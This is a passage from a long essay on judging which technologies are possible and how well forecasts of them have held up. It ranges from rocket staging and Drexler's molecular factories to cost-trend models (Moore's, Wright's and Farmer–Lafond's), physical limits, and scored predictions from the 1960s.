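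Leonardo da Vinci was right that flight was possible, because birds do it. In a notebook passage collected in Discovering da Vinci's *The Flying Machine*, he calls a bird "an instrument working according to mathematical law" and says that people can reproduce it. Birds are an existence proof, which is a working example, often in nature, that shows a capability breaks no physical law. Because an existence proof needs no theory, it is stronger evidence than a drawing.

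However, an existence proof shows only that what the example does is possible. Birds show that things heavier than air can fly, but not that something as heavy as a person can fly on a person's strength. A cyclist showed that in 1977 by pedalling the Gossamer Condor round a course in California. The aircraft had a propeller, a 29-metre wingspan and a frame weighing about 32 kilograms. Human-powered flight with flapping wings took until 2010, when a University of Toronto team kept a craft in the air for 19 seconds after a car had towed it up. People use the brain as a similar example in arguments about general AI, and long-lived animals in arguments about ageing, and there too they dispute how much the example shows.

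### Reaching orbit on paper

Drexler's favourite precedent is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes him as saying that engineers of the early twentieth century could not build large aerospace vehicles, but understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the weight and strength of a well-made aluminium structure. That was enough to give them confidence in multistage rockets.

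A rocket moves by throwing exhaust backwards. If it has mass m and expels a small mass dm at speed vₑ, conservation of momentum means that it gains a speed of vₑ·dm/m. Adding up the gains as the rocket gets lighter gives the rocket equation, which Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, m₀ the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. A low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometres per second, and climbing through the air against gravity adds roughly 1.6, so the rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second.

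In 1919 Goddard reported measuring exhaust speeds of about 2.4 kilometres per second, using smokeless powder in a steel chamber. At that speed, m₀/m₁ has to be e^(9.4/2.4), or about 50, so everything except propellant would have to fit into two per cent of the launch mass. If hardware makes up ten per cent of the launch mass, the rocket reaches only 2.4 × ln 10, or 5.5 kilometres per second, even with no payload. A bigger rocket with the same mass ratio would go no faster.

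The solution is to drop the empty hardware on the way up. With three stages, each has to supply a third of the speed, and each burn leaves 27.1 per cent of the mass it started with. The other 72.9 per cent is propellant. The stage's hardware weighs a ninth as much, or 8.1 per cent, which leaves 19 per cent for the later stages and payload. After three stages, the payload is 0.19³, or 0.0069, of the launch mass, so putting a tonne in orbit takes about 146 tonnes at launch.

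Ten per cent may be too hopeful. Hardware made up about a quarter of the German V-2 missile of 1942, not counting its warhead.

| Hardware, as a share of each stage | Stages | Tonnes at launch per tonne in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Cannot reach orbit |
| 10% | 3 | 146 |
| 25% | 3 | About 45,000 |
| 25% | 5 | About 630 |

The worse assumption makes the three-stage rocket absurdly large, but two more stages bring it back to a size that people could build. Being wrong about the hardware therefore changes the cost of reaching orbit, but not whether it is possible. This margin for error is why the argument was already sound in 1919, 38 years before Sputnik.

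Goddard planned to feed powder cartridges one after another into a single chamber, but he never got the mechanism to work properly and switched to liquid fuel. The case for orbit survived because it depended only on an exhaust speed and a hardware fraction, which other designs could match. Freitas and Merkle (2004) defend paper designs in a similar way in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, arguing that some part will almost certainly prove unworkable but that there is usually more than one way to do its job. This defense holds only if a substitute exists. The equation also left out how to steer the rocket and keep the engine from exploding, and engineers spent much of those 38 years on such problems.

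### A factory made of molecules

Drexler proposes a desktop factory that builds objects by joining molecules at exactly chosen places, an approach he now calls atomically precise manufacturing. Tiny arms and conveyors would bring reactive molecules to a workpiece and press them together where a bond should form, a process called mechanosynthesis. Larger machines would then join the resulting blocks. His existence proof is the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by adding amino acids one at a time in the order that a strand of RNA specifies.

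The grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists the capabilities Drexler claims in *Nanosystems*. They include placing molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, performing more than a million operations per second in each device, and making a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

These figures are at least consistent with one another. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that performs a million operations a second completes 10¹⁰ in 10,000 seconds, so if each operation adds one atom, the factory needs 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. The arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms (Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*), so all the arms together would weigh less than half a gram. That leaves plenty of room for conveyors, motors and cooling.

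Heat is a more serious threat, since at this scale it constantly shakes every part. Drexler's rule is that any unwanted change should face an energy barrier of at least about 50 k_BT, where k_BT is the typical thermal energy at temperature T. If a part has 10¹³ chances a second to cross the barrier, each with probability e⁻⁵⁰, it fails about once in sixteen years. Across 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, that is about ten million failures a second. A real factory would need higher barriers or many spares, and Drexler's design includes spares. Stiff structures can have higher barriers, because 50 k_BT at room temperature is about 1.3 eV and the bond between two carbon atoms is 3.6 eV.

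Drexler also claims that such factories could build more factories, doubling their total mass in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, given enough raw material and power, a gram of machinery would become a thousand tonnes in about three and a half days. This explains both the excitement about the idea and the alarm about "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume everything. Drexler's first book proposed free-roaming replicators, but he has since dropped them because he considers them needlessly complex.

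### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought mechanosynthesis could not work. In Scientific American in September 2001, he argued that a machine controlling a reaction would have to control every atom near the site, so it would need many "fingers". He said these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler reprints the exchange that followed.

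In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule rather than each of its atoms, which stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then changed his argument. If the machine used something like an enzyme, he wrote, it would need water and could not make anything unstable in water, which would exclude silicon crystals, steel and most of the materials of modern industry. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it. Drexler answered that his factory had no enzymes. Conveyors would keep reactive molecules apart until they were supposed to meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules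 together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably this way probably made up "a very, very short list".

Smalley's argument about fingers repeats Bickerton's mistake of ruling out only one method. His claim about water was wrong as he stated it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a commentary that Drexler prints after the letters, points out that the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov had shown in 1984 that enzymes can work in other liquids. But Smalley's last objection, which doesn't rely on a law of nature, is a good one. He asked how many reactions a machine could carry out reliably by position alone, and neither man could answer that by writing letters.

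Freitas and Merkle print Smalley's verdict that mechanical nanobots are ["simply not possible in our world"](Freitas and Merkle)

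## How far can a measured trend be carried forward?

A design can show that a machine is possible, but not when anyone will build it. Forecasters usually estimate dates by trend extrapolation, which means measuring how fast something has improved and assuming that rate will continue. Researchers have tested this method most thoroughly on technology costs.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Transistors became cheaper as they shrank, and forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any cost that changes by a fixed percentage each year:

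p(t) = p₀ e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by just under 10 per cent a year.

An older rule leaves out the calendar. As *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) recounts, Theodore Wright noticed in 1936 that the cost of aeroplanes depended on how many had been built:

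p = B x^(−w)

Here x is the total number ever produced, and B and w are constants for the product. Every time x doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate. For solar panels, the industry's annual roadmap, ITRPV (2026), puts the learning rate at 26 per cent from 1976 to 2025.

The usual explanation for Wright's law is that firms learn by making things. If that is right, a government can make a product cheaper by buying a lot of it early. Under Moore's law, the price falls at the same rate however much anyone buys.

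Price records seldom show whether Wright's law or Moore's law is correct. If production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x grows as e^(gt), and Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = −wg. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found these two roughly tied for first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the production figures for the years being forecast, but the two rules still made highly correlated errors.

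### A forecast with an error bar

The simplest way to use Moore's law is to plot the logarithm of the cost against time, fit a straight line and extend it. This treats any departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assumed instead that the price has no line to return to. Each year, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

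y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks have a typical size (standard deviation) K. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest y and add τ times the average yearly change over the previous m years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. First, τ new shocks will arrive, and together they have a variance of K²τ. Second, m years of data give only an estimate of μ. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and carrying it forward τ years multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

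expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when τ = m. If a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, a wrong estimate of the trend is therefore likely to cause more error than later shocks. If K is 0.15, a typical shock moves the price by about 15 per cent. A forecast for 20 years ahead is then typically wrong by a factor of 4.5 with a 5-year record (m = 5) and by a factor of 2.3 with a 33-year record (m = 33).

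The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data. If errors are measured in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error rises by a further factor of (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 when m = 5.

### Testing the method on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means using older data to forecast later data that is already known. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, power generation, household goods and food, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each technology and every possible starting year, they used only the six most recent prices (m = 5) to forecast all the later ones. This gave 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

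If the formula is right, errors from different technologies should follow a single distribution once each is divided by that technology's K and adjusted for the horizon. They did, and the errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if the shocks were independent. A year in which a cost fell unusually fast tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock, θ, carry over into the following year:

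y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here v is the new shock in each year. The expected squared error becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors over the whole range of horizons. That value implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next.

This value of θ is a little suspicious, because Farmer and Lafond got an average of about 0.25 when they estimated it directly from the price records, which is too low to explain the forecast errors. The higher value may reflect something else, such as improvement rates that drift over the decades. They accept that using a single θ for every technology is probably wrong, but the individual records are too short to give reliable separate values. In their main comparison, longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they tried, which suggests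 that improvement rates are fairly stable.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Typical yearly shock, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | 0.07 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | 0.22 |

The main weakness of the test is how Farmer and Lafond selected technologies. They left out 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, based on complete records that a forecaster in 1970 would not have had. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that did improve. Even for those, progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

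The selection hides cases like coal, which costs about the same now as in 1890, after inflation. Its price has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, and Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish its history from a random walk with no drift. Solar modules, by contrast, fell in price by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013.

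Known physics allows both solar modules and coal power, so it does not explain why their cost trends differ. Manufacturers make modules in factories and have found many ways to use less material and labour. Coal miners have also improved their methods, but they use up the easiest seams first. More efficient power stations could not lower the cost much either, since a typical coal plant already turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Farmer and Lafond point out that even doubling this efficiency would only halve the fuel bill, while the cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

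### The price of a solar module

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used μ = −0.10, K = 0.15, m = 33 and θ = 0.63, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. The middle forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for the logarithm of the price. For the price in 2030 to be no lower than in 2013, its logarithm would have to be 1.7, or about 1.65 standard deviations, above the middle forecast. The chance of that is roughly 5 per cent, the figure Farmer and Lafond published.

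The same calculation for 2025 gives a middle forecast of $0.25, with a 95 per cent range from about $0.05 to $1.27. According to ITRPV, the average spot price at the end of 2025 was $0.09 in 2025 dollars, or about $0.065 in 2013 dollars. That is near the bottom of the range, and the formula gave only about a 5 per cent chance of a price that low. The price had fallen by about 19 per cent a year since 2013, nearly twice the historical rate.

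The comparison is not exact, because the roadmap's figure is a year-end spot price and Farmer and Lafond's prices came from market research firms. A glut also depressed the spot price. At the end of 2025, factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, but they shipped only 706. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes a small rise in price during 2025 to Chinese reforms that stopped manufacturers from adding capacity. Prices also vary widely between countries. The median price of a module assembled in the United States was $0.30 in July 2026, which is close to the middle forecast after adjusting for inflation.

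Wright's law would have done only slightly better. The world had installed about 140 gigawatts of solar modules by the end of 2013, and manufacturers had shipped 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which is about four and a half doublings. At a learning rate of 26 per cent, the price would have fallen from $0.82 to $0.21. That is still three times the actual price, even though the calculation uses the real production figures and a learning rate that reflects the recent price falls.

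Other tests have found errors in the same direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) made forecasts for six energy technologies as if from various past years, and compared them with actual costs in 2019. The models based on Moore's and Wright's laws did better than panels of experts, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the shocks to different technologies are correlated, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident about the total cost of an energy system. This matters for studies such as *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022), which used these methods to estimate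 that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars.

### Growth that levels off

Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth in solar energy production, and this forecast did badly. They noted that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027 if the trend continued, but warned that they had no good estimate of the error. The 2,844 gigawatts installed by the end of 2025 can generate roughly 3.5 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, about 4 per cent of the useful energy the world consumes. Shipments of solar panels hardly grew between 2024 and 2025.

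A cost can fall by 10 per cent a year for ever without reaching zero, but a market share cannot go above 100 per cent. Quantities with a ceiling often follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t−t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date at which x reaches half of L. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L e^(k(t−t₀)). When x has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 5 per cent higher than the curve. Noise in the data can hide a difference that small, so two technologies with very different ceilings can have nearly identical early records.

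Forecasters who fit an S-curve too early tend to get its ceiling wrong. Wagenvoort's *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026) found that the standard methods underestimate the ceiling on average, and that this can happen even when the data cover 30 per cent of the curve. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), which compares S-curves with neural networks, notes that accuracy also drops significantly if the assumed shape of the curve is wrong.

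Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use a better method. They collected the growth records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that a lopsided S-curve, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, fits most of them well. In hindcasts, their forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the real figure, even when they started at 5 per cent of the final level and looked decades ahead. For solar power in 2050 they forecast about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90 per cent range of 18 to 290. The central figure is about as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources. Like the 53 technologies, the 120 are survivors, because the study includes only technologies whose records cover a complete S-curve, which leaves out any that faded early.

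A new technology can take over when an old one levels off. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes Ray Kurzweil's theory that each technology follows an S-curve and is followed by a steeper one, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a model of this kind to data on AI ability. It proves that if progress is the product of several S-curves spaced evenly in time, it grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, and then levels off. Kurzweil's exponential therefore needs a constant supply of new S-curves, and the past record does not show whether another one is coming.

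### Two physical ceilings

For some quantities, physicists can calculate the ceiling without any trend data. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit of information. A bit can be in one of two states, and erasing it leaves only one, whichever it was in before. This reduces the bit's entropy (a measure of how many arrangements a system could be in) by k_B ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

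E = k_B T ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Physicists in Lyon tested it in 2012 by erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny bead held by a laser. The slower they erased it, the closer the heat came to the limit.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses up to 700 watts and can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. An operation that replaces two 16-bit numbers with one loses 16 bits, for which Landauer's minimum is about 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The chip uses about 15 million times as much, so efficiency could double about 24 times before reaching the minimum. If it doubled every two and a half years, the trend could last about another 60 years. The trend would probably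 end sooner, because a bit also needs protection from random heat. If chips had to use 50 k_B T for each bit, the energy margin Drexler allows for his molecular machines, the trend would end about six doublings earlier.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, though, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be done in steps that can be run backwards, which in principle avoids the limit. Nobody has built a practical computer that does this at scale. Still, treating Landauer's limit as the end of all progress in computing would repeat Bickerton's mistake.

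The ceiling for solar cells is much closer. An ordinary cell has one junction, a boundary between two semiconductor layers where light is turned into current. Electrons need a minimum energy, called the band gap, to break free. Light particles with less energy than this pass through unused, and those with more lose the excess as heat. The cell must also lose some energy by giving off light. The method William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser worked out in 1961 shows that a single-junction cell can turn at most about 33.7 per cent of ordinary sunlight into electricity, with a best band gap of about 1.3 electronvolts. Silicon has a band gap of 1.1 electronvolts and suffers a further internal loss, so its limit is about 29.4 per cent.

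The best silicon modules on sale in 2025 had an efficiency of 24.1 per cent, according to the ITRPV roadmap, which forecasts 26.3 per cent within ten years. Silicon's efficiency limit leaves room to improve by only about a fifth. This limit, too, applies to only one design, the single-junction cell. A tandem cell has two junctions made of different materials, each suited to a different part of the spectrum. In 2025 the Chinese company LONGi announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 34.85 per cent, more than any single-junction cell could reach in ordinary sunlight. The roadmap's contributors expect mass production of tandem cells to begin around 2027.

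The efficiency ceiling also has little effect on the price trend. Efficiency has risen about fourfold since the first practical silicon cells, which were about 6 per cent efficient in 1954, while the price has fallen by a factor of thousands. Most of the savings came from cheaper manufacturing, where the obstacles are economic. At June 2026 prices, for example, the silver in a typical new cell cost about 2.5 cents per watt, more than a quarter of the price of the whole module. PV Tech reports that manufacturers are replacing some of the silver with copper.

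### Curves that run past the speed of light

In May 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, published an essay called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", in which he plotted the top speed of vehicles over time and extended the curve. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, quotes his conclusion that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982". Stine thought it might happen earlier. He also extended the trend in life expectancy and concluded that anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents.

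His speed curve was steeper than an exponential, so it could become infinite on a particular date. An ordinary exponential also gives an absurd answer. In October 1947 Chuck Yeager flew at about 0.31 kilometres per second, and in April 1961 Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 7.8. An exponential through those two points reaches the speed of light in about 2005.

Stine could not have found the light-speed limit in his data. The limit comes from relativity, which physicists had tested on fast particles. All the speeds on his graph were tiny compared with the speed of light, and at such speeds relativity makes almost no difference. His lifespan curve was just as misleading, since people born in 2001 are now in their mid-twenties and still ageing. Yet no known law sets a maximum human age in the way that relativity sets a maximum speed. Stine's method predicted one future that physics forbids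 and another that may be possible, and he had no way to tell them apart.

The speed record for human travel stopped rising long before relativity mattered. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 11.1 kilometres per second on their way back from the Moon in May 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since. That is about one 27,000th of the speed of light, and known physics allows far higher speeds. NASA's uncrewed Parker Solar Probe reached about 190 kilometres per second in 2024 by falling towards the Sun. The crewed record stopped rising because a chemical rocket can take people to the Moon and back at Apollo 10's speed, and governments have not paid to send them further. A physical limit therefore sets only the latest point at which a trend can end.

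When Broderick (1996), in *Re: PREDICTION*, asked Stine about his old forecasts, Stine stood by them and said that science fiction was still too conservative. But in 1973 he had used a very different method. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, describes an article in which he designed a voyage to the stars using only what engineers already knew or could reasonably develop. He left out faster-than-light travel, so he planned a fleet of huge ships whose passengers would spend generations on the way.

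## How good have past forecasts been at telling the possible from the impossible?

In the 1960s, forecasters published long lists of future technologies with predicted dates, most of which have now passed. A forecast such as "fusion power by 1990" can fail because the technology is physically impossible, or because people took longer than expected to develop it or lost interest. Most scorers count only whether the technology arrived on time, so a forecaster with a good grasp of physics can still score badly.

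### Three lists from the 1960s

The most systematic exercise took place at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts for their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, and 82 took part. These included Clarke and his fellow science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The experts formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons.

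The organisers used the Delphi technique, which keeps experts apart so that nobody gives way to a famous or persuasive colleague. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, the science panel named inventions that its members thought urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. For the resulting 49 items, the experts then estimated the probability of each being achieved in successive future periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert thought an item had a 50% chance of being achieved. They reported the median year and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In later rounds the experts saw the group's figures, and those who disagreed strongly could give their reasons.

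The gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. Some of that narrowing came from changing the question. The automation panel first had to say when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The organisers then asked instead about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and later explained that "understands" meant only that it could answer printed questions. The panel's final median date for this machine was 1990.

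In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke guessed, decade by decade, when future advances would arrive. According to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, he expected fusion power by 1990, colonies on other planets by 2000, a global library by 2005 and control of gravity by 2050. A copy of the timetable that tinerj posted on a pilots' web forum gives 2010 for the library and adds interstellar probes in 2020 and machines more intelligent than people in 2080. Time's *Latter-Day Jules Verne* adds immortality by 2090.

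Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and his colleague Anthony Wiener produced the third list. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) named a hundred innovations that they said would "almost certainly occur" by the end of the century. Their book *The Year 2000*, published the same year, added 25 less likely ones and ten far-out possibilities, which they expected after 2000, if ever.

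| Subject | Gordon and Helmer's experts | Clarke | Kahn and Wiener | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | A machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests, 1990 | Artificial intelligence, about 2000; machines more intelligent than people, 2080 | Computers as general intellectual collaborators "to some degree", almost certain by 2000; "true" AI, less likely | Collaborators in daily use; AI ahead of people at some intellectual work |
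| Longer life | Drugs that add 50 years to the life span, between 2020 and 2100 | Immortality, 2090 | Higher life expectancy, postponed ageing and limited rejuvenation, almost certain by 2000; life expectancy well above 150, far-out | Life expectancy higher; no proven treatment that slows human ageing |
| Interstellar flight | A crewed voyage lasting generations, possibly under way by 2100 | Probes, 2020 | Far-out | Two working probes in interstellar space; none sent to another star |
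| Control of gravity | Middle of the twenty-first century; at least a quarter said "never" | 2050 | Far-out | No known method |

The RAND experts were right that a machine could do well on IQ tests, but their median date was about 35 years too early. Systems that could read questions and diagrams and answer them as well as the strongest human test-takers appeared only in the mid-2020s. Clarke's date of 2080 now looks too late, because AI systems have already proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, though they have not overtaken people at everything.

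The item on longer life is harder to score because it combines three claims. Kahn and Wiener forecast longer life expectancy, postponed ageing and rejuvenation. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 70 years in 1967 to about 77 in 2000, so the first claim was roughly right. Nobody had postponed ageing or rejuvenated anyone by then. The longest human life on record was 122 years when Wired reported on the subject in 2002, and it still is.

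Whether Clarke's forecast of interstellar flight was right depends on what he meant by a probe. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, left the region dominated by the solar wind in 2012 and reached one light-day from Earth in November 2026. The nearest star to the Sun is more than 1,500 times as far away, and Voyager 1 is not heading for it. Known physics allows a faster probe with a destination, but nobody has paid for one.

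Unlike the other entries in the table, control of gravity needs new physics, at least in the sense the forecasters had in mind. Gordon and Helmer suggested weightless combat vehicles as one use. Any mass alters the gravitational field around it, but a tonne of lead a metre away pulls on a person about seven billionths as strongly as the Earth does. All known matter attracts other matter, and no known material blocks gravity. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that their experts did not reject the idea outright.

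### What the experts' ranking missed

The science panel's final list had 31 items in order of median date. Two clearly needed new physics. Control of gravity came 28th, and the use of telepathy and extrasensory perception in communications came last. An anti-gravity drive for spacecraft came 39th on the space panel's list of 48. The experts placed all three towards the end of their lists, and none of them exists.

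Gordon and Helmer's panel did not separate items that would need new physics, such as gravity control, from items that were merely hard. Recording information directly on the brain for education came 29th on the science list, with a median date of about 2600. Gordon and Helmer warned that dates so far ahead mean little, but the panel thought people would probably learn to control gravity centuries before they could write a lesson into a brain. Brains already store lessons as physical changes, so writing one in needs no new law of physics. The dates alone cannot show whether an expert had in mind difficult engineering or a gap in physics.

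Most of the predicted developments that came late, or have not come at all, broke no known law of physics. The RAND experts expected controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s, a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, general immunisation against bacteria and viruses by the mid-1990s, and a landing on Mars by 2000. None of this has happened, but fusion powers the Sun, and a Mars mission would use the same physics as the rockets that took people to the Moon in 1969. The panel's forecast for genetic disease was much more accurate. Its median date for correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes was 2000, and in April 2000 doctors in Paris reported that they had used this method to restore the immune systems of babies with an inherited immune deficiency.

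The quartiles were a fair guide to how uncertain the dates were. On average, the gap between them was about as long as the time from the forecast to the median date, so for an event with a median date of 2000, the middle half of the answers ran from about 1988 to 2024. Even so, the actual date for the IQ machine fell about 25 years outside its quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

### How people have scored forecasters

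In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the hundred "almost certain" innovations in *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 or 2 meant that the innovation had happened, 3 that it had not happened yet but might, 4 that the forecast was just wrong, and 5 "what were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent were.

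The scale separates a late forecast from a mistaken one, but averaging the scores loses this distinction. If four judges give a forecast 1 and four give it 3, the average is 2 and it passes, although half the panel thought the predicted event had not happened. If seven judges give it 2 and one gives it 3, the average is 2.125 and it fails.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepts Albright's scoring but points out that nobody knows what score to expect. No one polled other experts in 1967 for comparison, and many of the items were vague. For example, the judges disagreed about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", though they agreed about direct broadcasts from satellites to homes.

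In the book, the authors wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the hundred estimates. They called the 25 further innovations "substantially less likely" and gave them odds equivalent to probabilities of about 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the hundred a chance above 83 per cent. If so, they should have expected at least 83 of the forecasts to come true, and about 45 did. That shortfall would be about ten standard deviations if the forecasts had been independent. They were not, since one mistaken assumption about, say, the cost of energy could make several wrong at once, but the shortfall is still large.

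The four forecasts that Albright's judges rated worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. None of them needed new physics. Bears hibernate for months, and the United States and the Soviet Union both dug large craters with nuclear explosives in the 1960s. Nuclear excavation was abandoned largely because of the fallout. The 45 per cent therefore measures how well the two men judged engineering, cost and demand.

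Accuracy also differed by field. Albright found that about 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Wang, in *Technological predictions*, saw a similar pattern in a collection of forecasts from *Popular Mechanics*. He judged that most of those from before 1950 had come true and that most later ones had not, apart from those about communications. This is an impression, because he was reading a picture book of selected predictions and did not count them. Many of the failed predictions he describes were of foods that chemists could perhaps have made but few people would have wanted to eat, such as butter made from petroleum and flour made from sawdust.

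Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored the predictions of well-known futurists, taking the names from a Wikipedia list to try to avoid choosing favourites. Several had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Kurzweil 7 per cent, and Kaku, who devised the three classes of impossibility, 3 per cent.

Kurzweil's supporters credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 predictions on a list of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the same list and arrived at 7 per cent. With a gap that wide, the percentage depends mainly on how generously somebody reads the predictions. Luu gives an example of a generous reading. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual rise was about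 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had moved the date for reaching more than a year per year to 2029.

Luu also scored some better forecasters, but chose them from memory, which weakens the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against rash ones. Anyone can get a high score by forecasting only what is nearly certain, so a percentage means little unless the scorer accounts for how bold the forecasts were.

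In 1995 seven futurists forecast the next three decades, and Drexler did worst. He expected that by 2026 engineers would have complete molecular assemblers, doctors could revive people frozen after death, and people would have copied human minds into computers. None of this has happened. He had done much better in 1986, when he wrote that a worldwide system of linked documents could exist within a decade. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

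Drexler's defenders reply that if the technologies he forecast arrive in the next 30 years, he will have been wrong only by a factor of two. That would make him a fair judge of what is possible but a poor judge of dates, which fits his own view that exploratory engineering cannot predict when a technology will arrive. But anyone whose forecast breaks no physical law can make the same reply, no matter how much time has passed. The missed dates do not show that molecular assemblers are impossible, and the case that they are possible still rests on the designs.

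### Newcomb and the flying machine

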